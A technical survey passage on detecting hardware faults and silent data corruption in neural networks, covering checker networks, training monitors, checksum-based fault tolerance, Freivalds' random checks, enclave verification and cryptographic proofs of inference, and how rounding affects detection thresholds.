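A second run can take less computation if it only approximates the first. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to image classifiers in *DeepDyve*, training a much smaller network, the checker, to imitate the large one. Both networks classify every image. If they choose the same class, the system accepts the answer. If they disagree, the large network runs again and the system accepts its second answer, whether or not the checker agrees with it.

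The main design question is how large to make the checker. A bigger checker costs more to run but disagrees less often, which saves reruns. If each of the checker's layers has a fraction α of the original width, it needs about α² of the original multiplications. Li and colleagues found that the share of images on which the two networks agree roughly follows b − a/α, where a and b are constants fitted to measurements. The total extra computation is then

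α² + 1 − b + a/α

and it is smallest when α is the cube root of a/2. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they measured a = 0.003 and b = 0.94, which gives a checker about 11% as wide as the original. The measured overhead was 9.18%. Less than one percentage point of this came from running the checker, and the rest came from reruns on the 8.38% of images where the networks disagreed without any fault.

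Li and colleagues tested DeepDyve with weights stored as 8-bit integers. They injected both random bit flips and flips chosen by an existing attack that searches for the most damaging bits. Coverage here is the share of fault-induced misclassifications that raised an alarm. The table also includes a simple range check, which raises an alarm when a layer's output goes more than 10% beyond the limits seen in normal use.

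| Images (classes) | DeepDyve overhead | DeepDyve, random flips | DeepDyve, chosen flips | Range check, random flips | Range check, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (43) | 2.56% | 94.93% | 99.21% | 3.15% | 0.12% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 9.11% | 75.94% | 97.85% | 9.12% | 44.48% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 27.42% | 80.79% | 99.63% | 13.01% | 98.95% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | 36.84% | 82.98% | 99.98% | 12.65% | 99.92% |

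The overhead rises steeply on the harder image sets because a small network imitates the large one less accurately there. Li and colleagues reduce the overhead by merging classes that the checker often confuses, such as cats and dogs. This causes fewer reruns, but the checker no longer detects a fault that changes the large network's output from cat to dog.

The high coverage of chosen flips is only limited reassurance, because the attack did not try to avoid the checker. It was designed to damage accuracy as much as possible, and the large changes it made were easier to detect than random ones. Li and colleagues argue that avoiding the checker would be very difficult, since the attacker would have to either make both networks give the same wrong answer or find images that the checker already gets wrong and inject the fault in time.

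Their assumption that the same fault will not affect two consecutive runs seems weaker. They base it on the minutes a Rowhammer attack takes to prepare, but a flipped weight stays in memory without any further attack. The large network will then probably repeat its mistake, and the system will accept it. The coverage figures count alarms, so they do not show how often the rerun gave the right answer. Reloading the weights from a clean copy before the rerun would correct the flipped weight but lengthen the delay.

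DeepDyve also depends on the answer being a single class. A small language model would often produce a different token from a large one even when no fault had occurred, and the resulting reruns would probably cancel most of the savings.

### Alarms for implausible values

A detector can rerun the computation only when a result looks abnormal, instead of computing every answer twice. The simplest version is a range check. The tester records the smallest and largest outputs of each layer on normal inputs, adds a margin, and treats any output outside these limits as a possible fault.

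The range check works well for huge errors, but most bit flips do not produce them. Suppose a layer's activations normally lie between −6 and 6, and one of them is 0.5 in bfloat16. Flipping its highest exponent bit takes it outside that range, but any of the other 15 single-bit flips leaves it between −0.5 and 1. In 8-bit networks the number format prevents very large values, which explains why the range check missed about nine in ten of the misclassifications caused by random flips in the tests above. The check's advantage is its low false-positive rate, at most 0.06% in those tests.

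A more sensitive alarm uses the pattern of the output. An image classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Cano-Páez and colleagues noticed that the other scores follow regular patterns. In one of their examples, a flipped bit made a small network classify a handwritten 5 as a 7. The score for 6 is normally the lowest for a genuine 7, but here it was among the highest. They therefore trained an auxiliary network, ESupNNet, to detect from the scores whether a fault has caused a misclassification. The training examples were correct classifications without faults, correct classifications despite a flipped bit, and misclassifications caused by a flipped bit.

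The auxiliary network increased the number of parameters by only 0.3% to 1.1%. On five image classifiers, it detected between 91% and 95% of the misclassifications, with false-positive rates between 2.6% and 12%. Cano-Páez and colleagues advise reloading the weights after an alarm and running the network again, which avoids DeepDyve's problem with flipped weights.

Those false-positive rates are high for a system in which faults are rare. If a fault causes one misclassification per million images, even the best of the five versions would raise more than 25,000 false alarms for each such misclassification. The rate in service could be higher, because the tests used only images that the original network classified correctly, and images that it gets wrong without any fault may also have unusual scores. The tests flipped bits in a fixed-point number format, which has no exponent bits, so the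 results may not carry over to bfloat16.

### Watching a training run

During training, unusual values of the loss, the gradient norm or the attention logits can signal a fault. Altenbernd and colleagues recorded all three while training small language models with faults injected into their matrix multiplications. The loss sometimes rose briefly. The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradients, was normally about 2 but reached values between 100 and 10¹⁹ after some faults in the backward pass. Attention logits, the raw scores that determine how much each token draws on the others, reached as much as 3 × 10²⁰ after faults in one particular multiplication.

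Jumps in the attention logits were strong evidence of a fault, but appeared only for that multiplication. The loss and gradient norm also jump in healthy training. Altenbernd and colleagues therefore based their alarm on the size of the changes that training makes to the weights, since this is what does lasting damage. Let R be the size of the update in the group of weights that changes most. The alarm goes off when

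ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG)

where ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is its average early in training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. With their preferred setting, α = 0.05, a rise of 100 in the gradient norm means that ΔR has to exceed twice its average to trigger the alarm. If the gradient norm rises by 1, ΔR has to exceed 20 times its average. An infinite or undefined gradient norm triggers the alarm immediately. This matters because a standard safeguard, which scales down large gradients, turns all of them into zeros when the norm is infinite. The whole step's work is then lost without an error message.

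After an alarm, the system recomputes the latest training step. The test used models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, trained for 10,000 steps each, with a fault about every 100 steps. In the smallest model, faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. The two larger models also recovered fully. Monitoring added roughly 1% to the running time, and fault-free runs had no false alarms. Without protection, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

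These results show that recomputing a step can repair the damage from large errors. They show less about coverage, because Altenbernd and colleagues chose the bits and multiplications that caused the most pronounced damage and switched the fault off during recomputation. With this formula, a fault that replaces gradients with zeros may also never raise an alarm, because ΔG is zero and the threshold becomes infinite when the gradient norm falls or stays the same.

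Four months later, in *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured which faults do lasting harm. Attention compares two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to set how much each token draws on the others. Faults in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at the time, but caused the largest differences at the end of training. Most other faults in the forward pass caused larger jumps in the loss that faded. An alarm based on sudden changes in the loss would therefore tend to miss the faults that do the most lasting harm.

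TrainSDC computes the queries and keys twice in every layer and compares fingerprints of the results. Each tensor has two fingerprints, one of which also depends on the position of each value, so several flips are less likely to cancel out. For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC relies on a plausibility alarm. The attention and feed-forward parts of each block add their output to a running sum of activations. TrainSDC measures how much each addition increases the typical size of this sum, and compares the increase on each GPU with the median on the others, which are training the same model on different data. After an alarm, TrainSDC discards the step's gradients and repeats the step.

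The backward pass has no such alarm. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of these to 1 can make a gradient enormous. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. This temporarily turns many of the exponent bits into 1s, so flips more often shrink a gradient than enlarge it.

Xia and colleagues tested the system on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, training from random weights on six GPUs. The system raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be up to about 0.3%, but a false alarm only means repeating one step. In the fault tests, they flipped four random bits in each of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 values at a time. The table gives the share of forward-pass faults that raised an alarm.

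| Corrupted values | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.42% | 40.94% |
| 1,000 | 83.87% | 69.23% |
| 100,000 | 86.35% | 78.41% |

The rise occurs because TrainSDC measures the typical size of the values in a whole layer, using the root mean square (the square root of the average squared value). In a layer with two million activations, a single wrong value has to be about 200 times the typical size to raise the root mean square by 1%. If ten values are wrong, each has to be about 63 times the typical size, and if 100,000 are wrong, each has to be only about 1.2 times.

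Corrupting more values did not always make faults easier to detect. The double computation caught every fault in the queries and keys, but the alarm missed 45 events at each of the three levels for faults in the attention weights, which come from comparing queries with keys. These faults occur after the part that TrainSDC computes twice, and they hardly change the size of the running sum. Lowering the threshold did not reliably improve detection either. In a separate test of the plausibility alarm with ten corrupted values, the lowest setting caught all 48 faults on Llama but raised false alarms in 16.5% of fault-free steps. On Qwen, it caught only 7 of 48.

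The final models were close to those trained without faults, even when the alarms missed more than half of the forward-pass faults. In ablation tests, Xia and colleagues used one part of the system at a time. With ten corrupted values, faults raised Llama's final loss by 0.0172. The increase was 0.0169 with double computation alone, 0.0144 with the plausibility alarm alone and 0.0003 with gradient scaling alone. Most of the benefit against small faults therefore came from scaling, which prevents damage, rather than from detection. With 100,000 corrupted values, scaling alone failed and the system needed all three parts. The total overhead was 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen.

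Xia and colleagues also tried the method of Altenbernd and colleagues on the same faults. With ten corrupted values, it reduced the rise in Llama's final loss from 0.0172 to 0.0108. With 100,000, unprotected training broke down completely, but the method limited the rise to 0.0054. Its overhead was 11% to 12%, compared with about 1% in the original study. The monitoring adds a fixed overhead to each step, so shorter training steps may explain some of this difference. With ten corrupted values, alarms based only on loss spikes or on infinities and NaN made almost no difference.

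### Wrong values that look ordinary

A rerun can repair only the errors that raise an alarm, and many hardware errors produce values that a healthy computation could have produced. Infinities and NaN made up only about 1% of the silent corruptions that Tung and colleagues simulated. Most of the real incidents that Lei and colleagues found had not triggered the usual alarms for infinity and NaN. One of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined made errors smaller than 0.001 in its matrix multiplications. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts on the defective GPUs also looked normal.

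Errors like these can be widespread and still hard to notice. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run's tensors by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from that of an unmodified run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Operators normally have no unmodified run to compare with, so a change this small would look like ordinary variation.

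Stricter limits catch some of these errors but also raise more false alarms. An attacker can also choose a fault that changes the answer while keeping every monitored quantity within its normal range. Repeating a random sample of the work avoids this weakness because the choice of what to repeat does not depend on how the result looks. To check every result without repeating all the work, a detector needs a smaller calculation whose answer must match the original whenever the arithmetic is correct, and such a calculation exists for matrix multiplication.

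## Checking matrix multiplications with checksums

If a matrix C is the product of A and B, a detector can compute the sum of each row of C from A and B alone, in far fewer steps than the full multiplication takes. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, used this to detect and correct faults in arrays of processors, and checksum checks on neural networks still use the same identity.

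### The checksum identity

Let e be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by e adds up each of its rows, so Ce is the list of C's row sums. The grouping of a matrix product does not affect its result, and therefore

Ce = (AB)e = A(Be)

The left side needs the finished product. The right side needs only the row sums of B, which the detector multiplies by A. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

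where each inner bracket is a row. The product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], with row sums 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by (11, 15) gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The two sides agree.

Suppose a fault changes the 22 in C to 30. The first row now adds up to 49, while A(Be) still gives 41, so the detector flags row 1. To find the wrong entry in that row, it also compares column sums. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying (4, 6) by B gives 62 and 72. The columns of the corrupted C add up to 62 and 80, so the wrong entry is in row 1, column 2. Subtracting the excess of 8 restores the 22.

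Huang and Abraham get all the expected sums from a single multiplication. They add the column sums of A to it as an extra row and the row sums of B as an extra column. The product then carries its own checksums:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the row check takes about 17 million multiplications and 50 million additions, while the product takes about 69 billion of each.

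### Errors that cancel

Some combinations of errors leave the sums unchanged. Each line of this table starts from the correct C.

| Change to C | Row sums (should be 41, 93) | Column sums (should be 62, 72) |
|---|---|---|
| +8 in row 1, column 2 | 49, 93 | 62, 80 |
| +8 and −8 in row 1 | 41, 93 | 70, 64 |
| +8 and −8 in row 1, −8 and +8 in row 2 | 41, 93 | 62, 72 |

Two errors of equal size and opposite sign in the same row cancel in the row's sum, so the row check misses them, but the column check catches them. Both checks miss four errors of equal size at the corners of a rectangle if their signs alternate. Huang and Abraham prove that the two checks together always detect one, two or three wrong entries, including entries in the added row and column of sums.

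Larger patterns of errors can go undetected if the wrong entries form a closed loop, in which each step leads to another wrong entry in the same row or column. Any 2n entries of an n × n matrix contain such a loop. Huang and Abraham therefore divide the entries among at least about n/2 processors, so that no single processor computes a whole loop. GPU software usually gives each processing unit a rectangular tile of the output, and a tile contains many loops.

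Errors in a loop escape the check only if they cancel exactly, which random errors rarely do. Huang and Abraham estimate that if one faulty processor computes the entire output and corrupts it at random, the check has at least a 98.4% chance of detecting the errors in a 5 × 5 matrix and at least a 99.99995% chance in a 20 × 20 matrix.

Real defects are less random than that. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, defects in control logic often replaced results with zeros. If the same multiplication produces both the product and its checksums, a fault that turns the whole output into zeros also makes every sum zero, so the check passes. Computing the checksum A(Be) separately avoids this.

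Correcting errors is riskier than detecting them. Zhao, Di and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a way to locate an error without column sums, using a second sum in which each value is multiplied by its position. In the example, this weighted sum for the first row should be 1 × 19 + 2 × 22 = 63, but the incorrect 30 makes it 79. The weighted sum is off by 16 and the plain sum by 8, so the error is in column 16 / 8 = 2.

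This works if only one value is wrong. Suppose that in a row of three, the values in columns 1 and 3 are both too large by 8. The weighted sum is off by 32 and the plain sum by 16, so the ratio is again 2, and the detector subtracts 16 from the value in column 2, which was correct. The row now has three wrong values instead of two, but it passes both checks.

Hari, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques*, detect errors and rerun the operation. They decided against correction for a related reason, as they knew of no evidence that real hardware faults usually corrupt just one value. The later simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, in which a single defect could corrupt many values at once, support that decision.

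### Random vectors

In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed a check that no fixed pattern of errors can reliably escape. It replaces the ones in e with a random vector r and tests whether

Cr = A(Br)

With r = (3, 1), Br is (21, 29) and A(Br) is (79, 179), which equals Cr for the correct C. Multiplying the corrupted matrix in the last line of the table above, [[27, 14], [35, 58]], by r gives (95, 163), so this check detects the errors that the row and column sums missed.

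A different r might have missed them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof that limits how often this can happen when each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let D = C − AB be the matrix of errors. The test misses them only if every entry of Dr is zero. Suppose the error in row j and column k is not zero, and fix all the entries of r except the k-th. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of Dr by the value of that error, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 1/2, whatever the errors are. The chance that 20 independent trials all miss them is at most about one in a million.

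Drawing the entries of r from a larger set S reduces the number of trials needed. At most one of the |S| numbers can produce a zero, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/|S| for one trial and 1/|S|ᵏ for k trials.

These bounds describe the worst case, and a random vector is not always better than a vector of ones. If only one value in C is wrong, the vector of ones always detects it, but a random 0/1 vector misses it half the time because it multiplies that value by 0. A random vector of +1 and −1 entries also always detects a single wrong value, and it still misses any given pattern of errors with probability at most 1/2.

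The proof assumes that the errors do not depend on r. An attacker who knows that r is (3, 1) can raise the first value in a row by 1 and lower the second by 3, which changes the weighted sum by 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0. A vector of ones is the extreme case because everyone knows it. An attacker who can only flip bits has less freedom than a dishonest server that can return any numbers, because the flips would have to produce errors in exactly the right proportion. But if the vector is fixed, that attacker has unlimited time to look for such flips.

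The order of the steps also matters. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), a protected module first freezes the inputs and the product returned by the GPU, and only then draws several secret random vectors and runs Freivalds' test. The module uses the same frozen copy afterwards, so nobody can swap the product between the check and its use.

### Exact sums in integer arithmetic

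Freivalds' bounds, like the identity, assume that the two sides are equal when there is no fault. Integer arithmetic guarantees this because the order of operations does not affect the result. The threshold can therefore be zero, and any difference is evidence of a fault. As Khosla points out, studies that use thresholds with integer networks, such as those by Xue and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, do so to avoid repairing harmless errors rather than to prevent false positives from rounding.

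With integers, a checksum can need more bits than the entries it sums. Adding up 512 8-bit weights, for example, can require 17 bits. Hari and colleagues designed their checks for 8-bit networks to store these larger sums in full. Huang and Abraham keep only the remainder after division by 2ʳ, where r is the number of bits in each entry. Both sides of the check then wrap around in the same way, so they still agree when there is no error. Errors that add up to a multiple of 2ʳ go undetected, but a single r-bit entry can never be wrong by that much.

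A detector for floating-point formats has to tolerate rounding, so the way it groups the sums affects which faults it can catch. Khosla first reduced each matrix to a single total and detected none of 1,800 samples with sign or mantissa flips. When he compared the sums row by row on the same workload, he detected 155 of 200 single sign flips. One wrong value is easier to distinguish from the rounding errors of its own row than from those of the whole matrix.

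### Precomputing part of the check

Freivalds' check saves little when the network processes a single input. In that case, the layer multiplies a list of activations x by a weight matrix W to produce a list y, and computing Wr for a new random vector r takes as many multiplications as computing y. This particularly affects language models because they generate an answer one token at a time.

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, avoid the problem by using the fact that weights do not change while a model is in service. Their system has a fast but untrusted GPU and a slow but trusted enclave, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates even from the machine's own operating system. The enclave draws a random vector s once, computes Ws once, and keeps both secret. The GPU computes each layer's multiplication, and the enclave tests whether

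y · s = x · (Ws)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

Suppose x = (1, 2), W is the matrix B from the earlier example, and s = (3, 1). The stored Ws is (21, 29), and the correct y is (19, 22). Both sides of the test equal 79. If the GPU returns (27, 14), which has the same plain sum as the correct answer, the left side becomes 95, so the enclave rejects the result.

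Slalom converts weights and activations to integers and does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. It checks each layer twice, using random entries between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, so a wrong layer passes with a probability of about 1 in 2⁴⁰. For a network of 50 layers, the chance that Slalom accepts any wrong result from the GPU is at most about 1 in 22 billion. Converting to integers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the image classifiers that Tramèr and Boneh tested.

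The enclave computes the nonlinear steps itself. In VGG16, a large image classifier, these steps took about 1.5% of the computation on one processor thread. Slalom processed up to 20 times as many images per second as an enclave running all of VGG16 alone. Part of the gain came from using less memory. The stored products take 36 megabytes, compared with 550 for the weights, and the enclave slowed down sharply when its data exceeded 128 megabytes.

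Reusing a secret s for n checks can make a miss up to n times as likely. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that s can also leak, because the GPU's operator learns something about it each time the enclave accepts or rejects a wrong answer. Drawing a new s after every alarm would limit the leak but would require recomputing all the stored products. The method also does not suit training, because the weights change after each batch and the stored products become useless.

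Merbaum and colleagues found a way to precompute part of the check without a long-term secret. In their system, a user with a small computer sends a prompt to an untrusted server and checks the server's multiplications. Recomputing a random sample of 40 out of 4,096 outputs, the simplest way to check with little computation, would have a 99% chance of missing a single wrong one.

They apply an error-correcting code to the outputs, which spreads any error over many encoded values. For example, if every error changed at least a fifth of the encoded values, 40 random samples would miss it about once in 7,500 tries. Encoding the weight matrix takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and anyone can verify the encoding because it involves no secrets. For each check, the user draws a new random sample after the server has committed to an answer.

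With this check, a laptop and a desktop computer generated text with Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, 81 to 270 times faster than when they ran it locally. This comparison favors Maverick because the model did not fit in either machine's memory. Perplexity changed by at most 0.04% for the two Qwen models tested, partly because Maverick uses integers only inside the multiplications and returns to floating point between them.

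### Weights that were already wrong

A checksum tests whether C is the product of A and B, not whether A and B are the right matrices. Suppose a flipped bit in memory turns the 6 in B into a 2 before the multiplication starts. The GPU multiplies A by the corrupted B without error and gets C = [[19, 18], [43, 38]], with row sums 37 and 81. If the detector reads the same corrupted B, it gets row sums of 7 and 15, and A times (7, 15) is also (37, 81), so the check passes even though C is wrong.

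If the operator computed Be from the clean weights when loading the model, the detector has stored (11, 15). A times (11, 15) gives the original (41, 93), and the detector flags both rows. The first row is off by 4 and the second by 12, because the activations that multiply the corrupted weight are 1 and 3. If both activations had been 0, the detector would have flagged neither row, but the wrong weight would not have affected the output either.

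The choice of matrix to sum therefore determines which faults the check can detect. In their checks on language models, Huang and colleagues sum the activations, multiply the result by the weights, and compare it with the column sums of the output. Both sides of the comparison use the weights as stored in memory, so the check detects arithmetic errors but not corrupted weights.

Like any sum, a stored row sum stays the same if one weight in the row is raised and another is lowered by the same amount. An attacker who can write to memory may also be able to change the stored sum. Secret random factors, as in Slalom, make such changes much harder to hide.

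### Convolutions

Convolutions take up most of an image classifier's computing time. In a convolution, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds the products. A layer applies many filters to the same input, and each produces its own output map.

Software often performs a convolution by rearranging the data into two matrices and multiplying them. The ordinary checksum works on those matrices, but Zhao and colleagues list three drawbacks. The software may use a different convolution method, the checksum misses errors made during the rearrangement, and its overhead exceeded 50% in their tests because the matrices were small and irregular.

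A better approach is to apply the checksum to the convolution itself. Convolving an input with two filters and adding the outputs gives the same result as adding the filters and convolving once, whatever method is used to compute the convolution. Suppose the input is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the filters are (1, 2) and (3, −1). The outputs are (5, 8, 11) and (1, 3, 5), which add up to (6, 11, 16). The sum of the filters is (4, 1), and convolving the input with it also gives (6, 11, 16).

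Hari and colleagues compared three versions of this check. All three cover the arithmetic and the output maps, but they differ in whether they detect damage to the stored inputs and weights.

| What the detector sums | When it computes the sum | Detects damage to filters | Detects damage to inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filters | Before deployment | Yes | No |
| The inputs | During each run | No | Yes |
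| Both | Filters before deployment, inputs during each run | Yes | Yes |

Summing both the filters and the inputs reduces the output to a single number. Checking that number can detect damage in more places, but errors can also cancel more easily, because any set of errors that adds up to zero across the whole output goes undetected. Summing only the filters gives the detector a separate sum to compare at each position in the image, so only errors at the same position can cancel.

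### Attention

Attention is harder to check because it has a nonlinear step, softmax, between two matrix multiplications. The first multiplication compares each token's query with the keys to produce scores. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The second multiplication uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. Modern GPU software merges the three steps and never writes the full matrix of scores to memory, so a detector cannot easily check each multiplication separately.

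Titopoulos and colleagues found that one sum can cover the merged calculation. If pₖ is the weight of token k and vₖ is its value vector, the output is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, and therefore

sum of the output's entries = p₁ × (sum of v₁) + p₂ × (sum of v₂) + …

The method appends the sum of each value vector's entries to that vector. The accelerator processes this extra entry like the others, and in the output it should equal the sum of the other entries. For example, suppose the weights are 0.25 and 0.75 and the value vectors are (2, 4) and (6, 10). The output is (5, 8.5), whose entries sum to 13.5. The extra entries are 6 and 16, and their weighted average is also 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 16 = 13.5.

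The check can detect a fault in the averaging but not one in the weights. If an earlier fault changes both weights to 0.5, the output becomes (4, 7), which adds up to 11, and the extra entry becomes 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 16 = 11. The check passes because the output and the checksum use the same scores and the same softmax total. By this reasoning, a flipped bit in a stored query should also go undetected. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.3% to 0.5% of silent faults that Titopoulos and colleagues measured, unless very few of their faults hit these shared values. A designer using this method should test such faults separately and probably add a check on the multiplication of queries and keys.

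VeriAttn, the system in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), uses Freivalds' check to let an enclave verify attention on a GPU. For the averaging step, the enclave stores the product of the matrix of value vectors and a fixed random vector. Each new token adds one row to that matrix, so the stored product grows by only one number. The exact test for integers does not apply because attention weights are floating-point numbers, so VeriAttn draws the random vector from a normal distribution and accepts differences up to a limit its designers set by measuring honest runs.

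### What the sums leave out

The check also cannot carry a checksum through any other nonlinear step. If a row of results is (−2, 5), its sum is 3. After a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, the row is (0, 5) and its sum is 5, which can't be worked out from the 3 alone. A detector therefore has to take its sums before this step. Hari and colleagues note that GPU software often merges the nonlinear step with the convolution to save time, so the values the detector needs never reach memory. Either the merged program has to compute the sums itself, or the operator has to split it, which slows the model. Huang and colleagues add that putting checksums into all the GPU programs that different language models use would take a lot of manual work.

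The nonlinear steps need a different kind of protection, and the obvious choice is to compute them twice. Slalom and Maverick do something similar by having the trusted side compute all the nonlinear steps itself.

Checksums can miss faults in control logic, which can make the output wrong even when all the arithmetic is right. If a fault makes the GPU skip a layer, the checks on the remaining layers still pass. If it makes the GPU read the activations of an earlier request, and the detector reads the same ones, both sides of the check will match. A fault could also make the processor skip the comparison. Huang and Abraham guard against a related problem by having a different group of processors add up each row, so that a faulty processor does not check its own results. Ordinary GPU software does not guarantee that different units do the computation and the check.

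Finally, a result can change after it has passed the check, while it is stored in memory for the next layer. Summing the activations as soon as they are ready and using that sum in the next layer's check shortens the unprotected period. Published detection rates often provide little information about any of these cases. Khosla's tests, for instance, injected no faults into the inputs, the running totals inside the multiplication or the control flow.

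### Proofs for a whole network

Cryptographic proofs can close most of these gaps. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) built *SafetyNets*, which they believe was the first such system for neural networks run on an untrusted server. It uses the sum-check protocol, which lets a server convince a client that a large sum is correct while the client does very little arithmetic.

For example, let g(x, z) = x + 2xz + 3z, and suppose the server claims that the values of g add up to 10 over all four combinations of x and z in which each is 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. The server first adds up over z only, which gives h(x) = 4x + 3, and sends this formula to the client. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 3 + 7 = 10. It then picks a random number, say 5, and asks the server to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) equals h(5), which is 23. The server replies with the formula 5 + 13z, and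 the client checks that its values at z = 0 and z = 1 add up to 5 + 18 = 23. Finally, the client picks another random number, say 2, and calculates g(5, 2) = 5 + 20 + 6 = 31 itself. The server's formula also gives 31 at z = 2, so the client accepts the claim.

A server that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost always gives different values on the false and the true line, and the server then has to justify another false value. Real systems calculate modulo a very large prime to make it unlikely that a false claim passes. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, SafetyNets accepts a wrong result with a probability below 1 in 2³⁰.

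Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, so the protocol applies to it directly. SafetyNets works backward from the output, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about its input, until the client can check the last claim against the input it sent. The client also checks the claims about the weights against its own copy of them, which exposes corrupted weights on the server. Creating the proofs added less than 5% to the server's work. However, the networks had only three or four layers and had to use squaring as their nonlinear step, since the protocol handles only addition and multiplication.

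Newer systems prove the outputs of full-size language models by using lookup tables for the nonlinear steps. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model, including the random choices between tokens and the decision to stop. A proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which also lets a company prove that an answer came from a particular model. According to Solberg, FlashProve has proved answers from a 400-billion-parameter model without revealing the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

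The proofs also require the server to run an integer version of the model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the bfloat16 original's most likely token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. On question sets, the scores of two Qwen3 models fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. An operator who can accept this difference might use proofs to audit selected answers, but their overheads make them far too slow to check all of a model's work for faults.

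## Setting the detection threshold when arithmetic rounds

On healthy hardware, the two sides of a checksum check often differ slightly because they round at different points. Suppose the exact entries in one row of a product are 257 and 261. Bfloat16 can represent only even numbers in this range, so the chip stores 256 and 260. The stored row sums to 516, while a checksum computed separately at higher precision gives 518. A fault that lowered one entry by 2 would cause the same difference.

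A detector therefore has to ignore differences up to some threshold. The better a designer knows how large the harmless differences get, the lower the threshold can be for a given false-positive rate.

### Worst-case bounds

The oldest approach calculates the largest error that rounding could cause. Let u be the gap between 1 and the next larger number that a format can represent. Each rounding changes a result by at most a fraction u. A sum of K products involves about K roundings, and in the worst case they all push the result the same way, so the error can reach about Ku times the combined size of the products. Smith, van de Geijn and colleagues (2015), in *Towards ABFT for BLIS GEMM*, use this as a detection rule. Their detector raises an alarm when

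largest difference between the two sides > Ku × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

where ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and ‖B‖ is the same for B.

The rule works only while Ku is small, because K roundings can multiply a number by up to (1 + u)ᴷ, which is otherwise not close to 1 + Ku. The textbook bound behind the rule requires Ku ≤ 0.01. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) worked out the values for K = 4,096, the width of the model they trained.

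| Format | u | Ku | Ku ≤ 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.00000012 | about 0.0005 | Yes |
| float16 | 0.00098 | about 4 | No |
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | about 32 | No |

Some papers define u as half this gap, which halves Ku but does not change the conclusion.

Using the formula in bfloat16 anyway would make the check useless. No row sum of a correct product can exceed ‖A‖ × ‖B‖, so a fault that replaced the whole product with zeros would cause a difference at least 32 times too small to raise an alarm. Ma and colleagues nevertheless saw several false positives on healthy machines when they ran the check in bfloat16. They attribute these to the failed condition, but ordinary rounding error should not exceed such a high threshold. The false positives may instead have occurred because the detector's own sums and norms lost accuracy in bfloat16.

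The bound also assumes that the chip rounds after every addition. In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) point out that AI accelerators typically multiply bfloat16 numbers but add the products in 32-bit precision, and round to bfloat16 only when they store the result. On an H100 GPU, the largest relative difference between the two sides stayed near 0.8% regardless of matrix size.

Even where the bound holds, it is usually far too pessimistic. Turmon, Granat and colleagues explain in *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection* that rounding errors partly cancel, so their total tends to grow with the square root of their number. For 4,096 roundings, the factor is 64 instead of 4,096. In designing checks for commercial processors on spacecraft, where radiation causes frequent upsets, they used the theory only to find how rounding error scales with the inputs.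 They then chose the threshold by measuring false alarms and detections at different settings. Thresholds based on average behaviour can detect faults orders of magnitude smaller than thresholds based on the bound can.

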